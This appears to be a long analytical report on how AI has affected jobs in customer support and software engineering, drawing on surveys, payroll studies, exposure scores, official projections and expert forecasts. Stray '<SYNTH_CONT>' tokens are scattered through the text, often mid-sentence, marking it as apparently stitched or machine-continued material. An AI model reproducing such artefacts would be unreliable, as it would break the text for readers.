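Famous cases are a poor guide to what typical employers have done, because companies that change nothing rarely make the news. Gartner reported in November 2026 that, of 275 customer service leaders surveyed, 21 percent had reduced staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7 percent. Forty-five percent had frozen hiring, and 7 percent had rehired people.

If a fifth of companies cut their staff by a sixth and the rest made no cuts, the average reduction is about 3.5 percent. This average counts every company equally, so the percentage of all representatives affected could be higher or lower. The share of leaders who said they had used AI to cut staff had barely changed since Gartner's October 2025 survey, when it was 20 percent, even though AI support agents improved a great deal over that year.

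Hiring freezes may matter more than cuts. More than twice as many leaders reported a freeze as reported a cut, and turnover in support is high enough for a freeze of several months to remove as many positions as the average cut. But a freeze can last a few weeks or several years, and some of the 45 percent of leaders who reported one may have frozen hiring for only a few kinds of jobs.

The 7 percent that had rehired were about 19 companies, compared with about 58 that had cut staff because of AI. If all 19 had made cuts first, about one in three of the companies that cut staff later rehired some people. Commonwealth Bank's mistake would then be fairly common, but two in three would still not have rehired anyone, so these figures don't show that employers generally regret the cuts.

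One reason for such regret is that employers often cut jobs before AI can do the work. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives in December 2025 for Harvard Business Review and found that 39 percent had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, while another 21 percent had made large ones. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

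The survey covered whole companies, whereas Gartner asked only about customer service, where AI was further along. Cuts based on actual use may therefore be more common in support than in the rest of the economy. Before cutting jobs, a support manager can let the AI close cases for a few months and see how many are left. A software manager who cuts jobs now is relying much more on expectations, because more code has not clearly produced more finished work.

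Many executives also invest in AI before they know whether it works. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64 percent said fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only one in four AI projects had delivered the expected return. An executive who has promised savings from such a project may find it easier to cut jobs than to admit that the project hasn't produced them.

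### Reasons to blame AI, and reasons not to

Almost every layoff has several causes, and employers can choose which one to mention. A chief executive who blames overhiring or weak sales admits a problem, while attributing the same cut to AI makes the company sound modern and well run. Block's shares rose sharply after its announcement. But investors are not always persuaded. Munis reports that by February 2026, Klarna's shares had fallen about 59 percent since its initial public offering.

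Companies that sell AI have an additional reason to exaggerate. So does a manager who wants to persuade the remaining staff to use new tools. A company that cuts jobs to offset its spending on AI can also truthfully say that it cut them because of AI, even though no AI does the work of the people who left.

Employers have equally good reasons to keep quiet. Customers may resent a company that replaces people with machines, employees may look for other jobs, and unions and politicians may take an interest. Siemiatkowski has accused other technology executives of not being fully direct about AI and jobs because they fear a backlash. He had his own reasons to be open, but the accusation is plausible.

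New York requires employers to give the state advance notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if technological innovation or automation was a reason. Employers that tick it must then say whether the technology was AI. By early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked the box. They included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had both talked publicly about AI's effects on their workforces.

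AI may have caused layoffs in New York that employers did not report, since an employer gains nothing by ticking the box and may attract unwelcome attention. The question is also hard to answer honestly. If a company dismisses 30 people after its support centre's AI starts closing a fifth of cases and a large customer leaves at the same time, a manager could defend answering either yes or no.

Amazon's executives have given varying accounts of AI's role in its job cuts. In June 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI would reduce the number of office staff over the next few years. When Amazon cut about 14,000 office jobs in October, a senior executive wrote to employees about how AI was transforming business. Days later, Jassy told investors that the cuts were mainly about the company's culture and that AI was not really driving them yet.

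Public statements therefore probably exaggerate AI's role in some layoffs, while official notices probably understate it. Nobody knows how large either error is, so averaging the two would not give the right answer. A more useful test is what work the AI was already doing when the jobs were cut. Klarna's claim needed careful reading, but the company could cite 2.3 million conversations its AI had handled. An employer that cites only what AI will soon be able to do has explained its decision but has not shown that AI has replaced anyone.

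### Positions that disappear without a layoff

Klarna's case also shows why a count of layoffs would miss much of what happened in support even if every employer were honest. According to HRreview, Siemiatkowski said of his own employees: "we're simply not recruiting, which means that we can avoid doing layoffs". And when Klarna needed fewer outsourced representatives, it bought less from its suppliers. Neither decision required it to dismiss anybody. (CX Dive reports that Klarna laid off workers when it introduced the assistant, but Siemiatkowski said at the time that the launch had led to no layoffs.)

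Suppose a company has 1,000 people in customer support and decides that, with AI, it needs only 830. It can remove the other 170 positions in several ways.

| What the company does | Does it report a layoff? | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 170 employees | Usually, if it must give notice | The people dismissed |
| Leaves 170 vacancies unfilled | No | People it would have hired |
| Buys less from a supplier | No | The supplier's staff, often abroad |
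| Moves 170 employees to other work | No | People it would have hired for that work |

AI took over the same work in every row, but only the first row would appear in a count of layoffs. People who leave voluntarily are correctly counted as quits in official statistics, but those statistics don't show whether the employer will replace them.

A supplier that loses business may dismiss its staff or move them to another client's calls. If it dismisses them, it notifies the authorities in its own country and will probably give the loss of a contract as the reason.

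Redeployment is kinder to the people involved, but it leaves fewer vacancies for outsiders. The engineers Salesforce moved filled positions that might otherwise have gone to outside hires, who the company says would have taken much longer to be ready.

Layoff counts miss more of AI's effect in support than in software, because support has high turnover and is often outsourced. Software companies can freeze hiring too, but when they want to shrink quickly they have to dismiss people, as Block did. Layoff counts could therefore make software engineering look harder hit even if AI had removed more positions in support.

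## What payrolls and headcounts show

Payroll records reflect positions that employers leave unfilled as well as those they cut, so they include much of what a count of layoffs misses. US payroll records show that since late 2022, employment in both customer support and software engineering has fallen among workers in their early twenties and grown among most older ones. The pattern is similar in the two occupations even though AI was closing support cases while it mainly assisted programmers.

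### A 19 percent shortfall for workers aged 22 to 25

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed full-time workers at companies that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

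*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings of how far a language model could speed up each task. A task gets full weight if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four with full weight and four with half, would score 0.6. The rating does not distinguish AI that assists with a task from AI that does it alone. Developers, customer service representatives and chief executives are all in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

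Across all ages, the records show no mass loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent in the whole sample. Growth has slowed recently. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment in highly exposed occupations was only 0.1 percent higher in July 2026 than a year before, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed.

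The youngest workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. This is the shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. About half of it comes from growth in the other jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers in exposed jobs lost them.

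Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. The shortfall among young workers was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since.

This shortfall arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs.

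A slowdown in hiring shows up quickly in this age group because people leave it by getting older. Suppose employers have 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25. Each year about 250 turn 26 and another 200 leave their jobs, so employers must recruit 450 people to keep the group the same size. If they recruit 10 percent fewer, or 405 a year, the group shrinks to 955 after one year and about 917 after three, without any dismissals. Older groups depend less on recruitment because people who already have jobs age into them.

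The size of the shortfall depends on how Brynjolfsson and colleagues handle missing job titles. ADP has none for about 30 percent of workers, so they filled in what they could from each person's other records. They estimate that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 percent with this method, and by 8 percent when they left out everyone without a title. Estimates that compare occupations within the same company also point to a decline, but they vary more with the choice of sample than they did in earlier versions of the study.

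### Developers and representatives compared

In July 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was 20 percent below its late 2022 peak, Richardson reports in *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data*. Employment of customer service workers the same age was nearly 11 percent below its peak. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks the ADP data monthly, showed the direction of change for each age group in October 2026.

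| Change since late 2022 | Software developers | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, by July 2025 | Down 20% | Down almost 11% |
| Ages 26–30, by July 2025 | Mostly flat | Mostly flat |
| Ages 31 and over, by July 2025 | Up | Up |
| Ages 22–25, October 2026 update | Large decline | Noticeable decline |
| Ages 26–30, October 2026 update | Modest decline | Noticeable decline |
| Older groups, October 2026 update | Mostly up | Up |

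In both occupations, the decline seems to have spread to people in their late twenties. Several years of low hiring would have this effect, because fewer 25-year-olds employed one year means fewer 26-year-olds employed the next. The spread doesn't necessarily mean that AI has started to do the work of more experienced people.

By July 2025, employment had fallen nearly twice as much among young developers as among young customer support representatives. If AI handling whole tasks were the main cause, one would expect a larger fall among the representatives, because some companies had let AI close support cases since 2024. Claude Code became generally available only in May 2025, two months before these figures, so coding agents can explain very little of the 20 percent fall among developers. Either older tools such as Copilot had already reduced the need for junior developers, or something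 other than AI was responsible.

Software companies had reasons besides AI to hire fewer people. Many had recruited heavily during the pandemic, so a comparison that starts in late 2022 begins when employment was near its peak. Interest rates rose from March 2022. A change to American tax law that year also stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development immediately, which made developers more expensive to employ.

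These reasons apply mostly to software. The gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations was 19.3 percentage points, and it was still 19.0 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations. A slump in technology hiring may explain much of the decline among young developers, but it cannot explain why young workers in other exposed occupations also fell behind.

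### Why both occupations lost beginners

AI that assists one worker can remove the need for another. Suppose a software team has four senior developers and one junior, who spends 40 hours a week on routine fixes. If an AI assistant saves each senior developer ten hours a week, together they can do the junior's work. The AI hasn't done anyone's whole job, and a person still checks every change, but when the junior is promoted or leaves, the team doesn't need to hire a replacement.

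In customer support, AI handles routine cases directly. New representatives often learn the job on these cases, so when AI takes them, a centre has less work to give beginners. Support and software engineering can therefore lose junior positions in different ways that would look the same in payroll data.

Employers' lower demand for beginners seems to conflict with the experiments, in which AI assistants often raised beginners' productivity most. One explanation is that the experiments compared beginners with and without AI, but an employer can also leave the routine cases to AI alone. A centre also needs fewer trainees at any time when beginners become productive sooner.

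Another explanation is the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and faster growth among experienced workers in those that rely on tacit knowledge. However, they measured codified knowledge largely by the formal education an occupation requires, and the pattern among young workers is no longer significant once they adjust for the share of graduates. The measure also suits software better than customer support, which relies heavily on codified knowledge but requires little formal education.

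How people use AI seems to matter more for employment than how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by their shares of automation and augmentation, using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Where the automation measure was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but where it was common, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

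In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give software as an example of an occupation where AI automates work. In more recent data, customer service representatives are in the highest automation group. The measure shows that people in both occupations hand whole tasks to AI, but it doesn't show whether anyone checks the results.

### How much of the decline is due to AI

Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, before ChatGPT, young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, because office work suffered less from the pandemic. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. If the fall were only a correction of the pandemic gain, it should have stopped around late 2022, but it continued.

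Education is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from AI. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and students who finished their education during the pandemic may have learned less. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap for the youngest workers shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 to 6, which could be chance. This adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may be best at the knowledge people learn in formal education.

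The problem is more serious for software than for support. In occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences between jobs more and less exposed to AI. In occupations where few workers have degrees, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. Support is closer to the second group, so weaker graduates are a less convincing explanation there. Software developers are mostly graduates, so it is hard to separate AI's effect on them from a general decline in demand for young graduates with this data.

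Meng and Chen raise another difficulty by applying today's AI exposure ratings to earlier recessions. Using official US industry data, they measured employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries relative to older workers and to other industries. By the end of 2025, this relative employment was about 16 percent lower than in late 2021 and 2022. But the same calculation gives a drop of about 15 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18 percent for the 2008–2009 recession, both before generative AI existed.

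An ordinary downturn can therefore produce the pattern that many people attribute to AI. But this time older workers' employment in exposed industries did not clearly fall, as it had in earlier episodes. There was also no recession after 2022, and the decline is larger than Meng and Chen usually find outside recessions. Still, when they shuffled the exposure ratings among industries within each broad sector, about 12 percent of the shuffles produced a result as extreme as the actual one, so the result could be due to chance.

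National surveys show smaller declines than ADP's records. In the American Community Survey, a large official survey of households, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations was 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024 and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data over a similar period. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 21 and 23 points. Many developers work in these industries, so the payroll figures may be a reasonable guide to software even if they exaggerate the national gap.

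If AI caused the decline, companies that adopted it should have cut junior hiring more than others did. The evidence is divided. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment in the United States fell sharply at companies that adopted AI, while senior employment hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar differences by age in Denmark, but employment changes at individual companies were unrelated to whether they encouraged staff to use AI. Companies that encourage employees to use a chatbot may be quite different from those that let AI close support cases.

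AI has probably reduced hiring of young workers in both occupations. Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot reduced technical hiring at some companies, which makes this more plausible for software, but Meng and Chen cite another study in which companies that adopted Copilot hired more junior engineers. Nobody can yet say what share of the decline AI caused. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimates with the fullest set of controls become statistically significant only in 2024, and other causes probably explain the earlier decline.

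### Total employment, pay and job listings in software

The United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, according to ADP research that Richardson cites. Employment in software was therefore weak before coding agents arrived. Since then, growth in older age groups has offset at least some of the losses among young developers, so a company may have about as many developers as before but fewer beginners.

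The latest official figures show that the American information sector lost 23,000 jobs in August 2026, compared with an average loss of 8,000 a month over the previous year, as HCAMag reports in *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). These figures are a weak guide to developer employment, because the sector includes publishers and broadcasters, which also cut jobs that month, and leaves out the many developers who work for banks, manufacturers and consultancies.

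Pay has changed less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, at every age. Developers aged 22 to 25 were a partial exception, as their pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT came out. This may not mean that anyone got a raise, because average pay would also rise if companies mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

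Economic theory predicts that when AI takes the easy tasks, fewer people keep the job but they earn more. Data on base pay show little sign of this rise in earnings so far, but they leave out bonuses, overtime and shares. Bonuses are an important part of pay for some representatives, and shares are for many developers, so the data could miss an important change in either occupation.

AI may have made job listings a less reliable measure of demand for workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs but fill a smaller share of them. A recovery in listings could therefore overstate the recovery in hiring. The content of listings may be more informative than their number. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior job listings increasingly leave out tasks that AI can do, which suggests that companies are changing beginners' jobs as well as offering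 fewer of them.

The payroll study leaves out companies founded after January 2021, so it would not show whether newer start-ups are hiring some of the missing beginners. But early evidence suggests that companies built around AI have smaller teams and more senior staff than other start-ups, so they are unlikely to make up for much of the decline.

### Call-centre jobs around the world

American payrolls are a particularly poor guide to customer support because so much of the work is done in other countries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that global call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, and the latest fall is the steepest. There were no year-over-year falls in the previous 62 quarterly readings, which go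 back to 2009.

The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but it stalled or fell after ChatGPT's release while other office work kept growing. A general economic slowdown would probably have affected both. The timing is consistent with AI as a cause, since AI began to close cases in 2024, but a fall of 5.3 percent over more than two years is much smaller than the resolution rates that AI companies advertise. Support centres had also grown quickly during the pandemic, so some of the fall may be a correction.

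Other reports describe an industry that is still growing. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo. Slok used data from a Philippine industry association to show that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. For India, the only evidence is that the national unemployment rate fell from around 7 percent in 2021 to 6 percent in July 2026. This is very weak evidence about call centres, because the rate covers every kind of work and 2021 was a pandemic year.

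The Philippine and worldwide figures could both be right. If the world had 10 million call-centre workers (an illustrative number), a fall of 5.3 percent would remove 530,000 jobs. If the Philippines had 2 million of them and added 8 percent, or 160,000, the rest of the world would have lost 690,000, or about 9 percent of its total. To lower costs, companies can move work to cheaper countries and hand some of it to AI at the same time. Call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States.

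The dates differ too. Most of the Philippine growth happened before AI could close many cases, and the Philippine figures stop in 2025, before the most recent and steepest fall in Revelio's data. If Philippine growth has slowed or stopped since, a ten-year total would not show it.

The two sources may also count different people. The association represents IT and business-process companies, which do technical support and back-office work as well as answering calls. If its 2 million includes all of those workers, the number answering customers could have stalled while the total grew. Revelio builds its data largely from online professional profiles. Many call-centre workers may not have one, or may be slow to update it after losing a job. Neither source counts every worker, and the industry association has a reason to present its industry as healthy.

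Slok thinks AI is causing the growth by making each conversation cheaper, which leads companies to serve more customers. For this to create jobs, demand for support would have to be elastic, which seems unlikely. Philippine employment was already rising every year before generative AI existed. Slok's explanation would be stronger if growth had sped up after companies adopted AI, but it stayed steady, which ordinary offshoring explains just as well.

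### Where call-centre workers go next

People who leave call centres rarely reach the better-paid office jobs that are still growing. Revelio followed workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs and found that 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success (helping business customers get more from a product) or software and data. Median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent in these moves. Half of the workers moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

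Only about one job changer in nine reached these better-paid roles, which makes retraining look less promising as a general answer. Some of those roles, including software and technical support, are also highly exposed to AI. But the figure doesn't measure what happens to workers whom AI displaces, because it includes people who left by choice and omits those who found no new job. Without a similar figure from before AI, we also can't tell whether moving up has become harder.

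The losses may matter most in poorer countries. According to an International Labour Organization working paper that Revelio Labs cites, few jobs there are highly exposed to automation, but those that are include a disproportionate number of the entry-level office jobs that have helped women and young people into stable work. If a call centre in Manila stops hiring, newcomers lose that route even if all its current staff keep their jobs.

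American workers differ greatly in how well they could cope with losing their jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) measures workers' capacity to adapt with an index based on factors such as savings, age and transferable skills. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million workers were in occupations with high exposure and low capacity, mostly clerical and administrative ones.

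Exposure alone is therefore a poor measure of how much losing a job would hurt someone. A developer who loses a job has usually earned enough to save and has skills that many industries want. A customer service representative is likely to have smaller savings and fewer such skills. The same percentage fall in employment would probably hurt representatives more, even if each developer lost more income in dollars.

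### What happened to telephone operators

Automation can affect people already in a job very differently from those who would have taken it later, as it did with telephone operators. Telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network.

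*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched to automatic telephone exchanges at different times. Automation removed most of the operators' jobs, but it did not reduce overall employment among the young women who entered the labour market afterwards, because clerical work and service jobs such as restaurant work grew enough to make up for the loss. But women who were already operators were more likely, ten years later, to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working.

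So far, AI seems to have done the reverse. Experienced developers and support representatives have mostly kept their jobs, while young people have found it harder to get one. This may be because employers made the change differently. A telephone exchange switched to the new machines on a particular day and then needed few of its operators. Most employers that use AI have instead hired fewer people as others left. A supplier that suddenly loses a large support contract is more like the telephone exchange, and its experienced staff could fare as badly as the operators did.

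Other jobs have not fully absorbed the young people who would once have entered exposed occupations. At the companies in the ADP study, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while it grew in every older age group. Restaurant work is still among the occupations less exposed to AI, but the clerical jobs that employed many young women after telephone exchanges were automated are now among the most exposed.

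## Forecasting which jobs will be taken over and which reshaped

Researchers score an occupation's exposure to AI by estimating how many of its tasks AI can do or is already doing, and they rate clerical work as highly exposed. Many forecasts of job losses start from such scores. Computer programmers and customer service representatives have almost equal scores on one of the newest measures, although AI entered their work in different ways. A useful forecast also has to consider whether anyone will check the AI's work and whether customers will buy more of that work.

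### How researchers compute exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) describe observed exposure, a measure they built for Anthropic. They start with O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations, and keep the tasks that a language model could in theory do at least twice as fast. A task counts as covered if people use Claude for it at work often enough. It gets full weight if that use is fully automated and half weight if a person works on the task with Claude. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

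Suppose a representative spends 50 percent of the week on routine questions, 30 percent on complaints and 20 percent on calling customers back. If AI answers the routine questions automatically, helps people write replies to complaints and makes none of the calls, the score is 50 + 15 + 0, or 65 percent.

Programmers have the highest score, 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives at about 70 percent and data entry keyers at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

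Theoretical scores are much higher than observed ones. Across computing and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covers only 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that legal limits, missing software and the need for human verification explain some of the gap. For example, an AI could in theory help authorise repeat prescriptions, but the two researchers have not seen Claude used this way.

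### What the scores leave out

Like Anthropic's other usage data, observed exposure does not show whether anyone checks the result. Code that two colleagues read before release can count as much as a support answer that goes straight to the customer.

The scores also leave out how tasks depend on each other. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combines five exposure measures, including Anthropic's, and warns that all five treat an occupation's tasks as independent. This omission is serious in software, where more code has led to longer reviews. Three of the five measures are theoretical, and these are also out of date because they assume AI no better than what was available in mid-2023.

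The Bureau sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. The technology news site TechInformed reports that representatives and web developers are both among the 206 occupations in the top group. Yet the Bureau expects the number of representatives to fall 5 percent by 2035 and the number of web developers to grow nearly 4 percent.

Even where exposure does predict decline, the relationship is weak. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10 points of observed exposure, the Bureau's growth projection for the decade is 0.6 points lower. An occupation with a score of 75 would therefore grow 4.5 points less over ten years than one with a score of zero. This comparison is also only between one forecast and another. They found no clear increase in actual unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers since late 2022, although they could have detected a rise of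 about one percentage point. However, people aged 22 to 25 were 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation. That result is barely statistically significant, but it agrees with the payroll records.

Another approach is to ask the people who do the work. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations and asked 52 AI experts to judge what AI could do. Both groups rated tasks on a scale from H1, where AI does everything alone, to H5, where it cannot work without continuous human involvement. Workers favoured automating 46 percent of the 844 tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. In 45 percent of occupations, workers most often wanted H3, an equal partnership.

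These answers are a better guide to what workers will welcome than to what employers will do. Support representatives did not get to decide whether AI would close cases. Investors do not seem to follow workers' wishes either. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks the start-ups were trying to automate, and 41 percent of the matches were to tasks that workers had little desire to hand over. The experts' ratings also date from May 2025 or earlier, before most programmers had used a coding agent.

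### Official projections for programmers and developers

American statistics separate programmers from developers, and the two have very different prospects. The table combines figures from several of the Bureau's 2025–35 releases.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 | +10.2% |
| Computer programmers | 110,800 | 102,700 | −7.3% |
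| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5.3% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,595,200 | 1,674,600 | +5.0% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −5.6% |
| Interpreters and translators | 73,900 | 75,400 | +2% |
| All occupations | 170.3 million | 176.2 million | +3.5% |

People in the occupation at the top of Anthropic's ranking mainly turn developers' designs into code. There is only about one such job for every 15 developer jobs, so the occupation's 75 percent score doesn't describe most software engineering jobs, though some people quote it as a figure for the whole field.

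Programming was also shrinking long before generative AI. Fortune (2025) reports that the United States had more than 300,000 programmers in 1980, more than 700,000 during the dot-com boom and about half that peak by 2025. These figures come from a household survey that counts far more people as programmers than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections do, so the line between programmers and developers is unclear. Some of the decline may just be a change in job titles. The Bureau's *Computer Programmers* forecasts that AI will automate some programming work and that developers will take over some of the more skilled tasks.

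The Bureau of Labor Statistics is cautious about new technology and generally adjusts its forecasts only when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change, according to its *Employment Projections* (2026). Even so, its projected growth for developers has fallen from 17.9 percent for 2023–33 to 15.8 percent for 2024–34 and now 10.2 percent.

### How earlier predictions turned out

The Bureau's older forecasts correctly predicted that the numbers of programmers and representatives would fall, but both seem to have fallen much faster than the Bureau expected. It projected that the number of representatives would fall by 162,700, from 2,982,900 in 2022 to about 2,820,000 in 2032, but there were only 2,666,000 by 2025. It projected that the number of programmers would fall from 121,200 in 2024 to 113,900 in 2034, but there were only 110,800 by 2025.

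Some of these falls may come from revisions, because each round of projections uses a new count. A drop of almost 11 percent in the number of representatives is also hard to reconcile with ADP's payroll records, in which employment of older representatives grew. Those records include only companies that were in the data throughout, so they leave out firms that closed.

Median pay for customer service representatives rose 13 percent, from $39,680 in 2023 to $44,770 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* and its earlier figures. Economic theory predicts fewer jobs and higher pay when AI takes the easy cases. But the number of jobs would also fall and median pay would also rise if companies moved their lowest-paid support jobs abroad.

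Researchers have often overestimated how quickly jobs would disappear because they measured what was technically possible. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They gave customer service representatives 55 percent and programmers 48 percent, a gap nearly as small as in Anthropic's measure, but gave application developers only about 4 percent. Bookkeeping clerks got 98 percent, yet the United States still has 1.5 million of them. Similarly, a 2009 estimate was that companies could move about a quarter of American jobs abroad, but Massenkoff and McCrory note that most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate a decade later.

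Predictions about customer support are often too vague to check. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described customer support as a kind of job that would be "totally, totally gone", but he gave no date. Global call-centre employment is only about 5 percent below its peak. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* predicts a further fall in job listings, which is easier to check, but listings have become a less reliable sign of hiring.

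Gartner was more precise in early 2026, predicting that half of the companies that had cut service staff because of AI would rehire people by 2027. By November 2026, its own survey suggested that at most about a third had done so, though the prediction could still come true.

### Will software engineering follow support?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that AI will not replace software engineers, however good it becomes at writing code. They divide the work into three parts: deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering a result that somebody is accountable for. AI has already taken over most of the execution. The other two parts limit how much a team can produce, because they need people who understand the program, the business and its customers.

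Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, including 40 for execution, and AI has cut those 40 to 10. The project now takes 70 hours. An AI that wrote perfect code instantly would save only another 10 hours, a seventh of the new total. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect further improvements in coding to matter less than past ones.

Their best evidence is the study by Demirer and colleagues, in which lines of code rose eightfold but releases rose far less. They also cite a dataset of coding-agent sessions in which only 44 percent of the code the agents produced ended up in the code developers saved. These developers volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical.

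Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make more of the decisions over time, but they don't think people will have less to decide. Once every company can leave a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives anyone an advantage, so people compete on harder decisions. They also expect demand for software to grow a great deal as it gets cheaper. Mechanised farming needed fewer workers because people can only eat so much food, but they see more room for demand for software to grow. A modern car, for example, already contains about a hundred million lines of code.

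The best counterargument comes from customer support, where people also make decisions and take responsibility for the results. A shop's managers can write a refund policy once and let AI apply it to a million cases. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, but a company can be liable for every answer without having anyone read them. If software companies could work the same way, they would still need people to make decisions and take responsibility, but perhaps far fewer of them. The company that He and colleagues studied has already accepted some code changes with only an AI's approval.

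Narayanan and Kapoor reply that releasing important code without understanding it would endanger the company, because "today's AI is so unreliable". But AI may become more reliable. They add that laws and professional norms could keep people in charge even then. That may be good policy, but it is weak support for a forecast, because governments and companies may choose differently.

Their case for jobs therefore depends heavily on demand, and the figures they cite are mixed. Federal Reserve economists found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer of these jobs than without AI. The total number could still rise, and some of the missing engineers may have started their own companies, which the study could not count.

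Forecasts of more powerful AI challenge the argument more directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in November 2026 that it expected AI to match the best AI researchers in 2027. Choosing which experiment to run is much like choosing what software to build, so an AI that chose experiments as well as the best researchers do could presumably do much of a developer's planning too.

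But an AI laboratory can adopt such a system much faster than a bank can. The laboratory knows the technology, can test ideas quickly and doesn't have to connect the AI to forty years of old programs. AI has been closing support cases since 2024, and most support jobs still exist. This argument would be somewhat weaker if the AI could do the slow work of adoption itself, including writing and testing the connections to old programs.

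The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The strongest argument for an earlier date is how quickly AI has moved on to longer software tasks. Even if Erdil is right, developers could lose many jobs long before 2040, because an employer can stop hiring juniors when AI does only part of the work. (The two forecasts do not contradict each other, since AI could match the best researchers years before it could do every job.)

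### Six questions about a job

Comparing customer support with software engineering suggests six questions to ask about any occupation. The table gives the answers for both, and for two other occupations that involve a lot of routine text or data.

| Question | Support | Software | Written translation | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is each case separate? | Mostly | No | Mostly | Partly, since errors carry forward |
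| What does a mistake cost? | Usually little | Often a lot | Anything from pennies to a lawsuit | Usually little if someone finds it soon |
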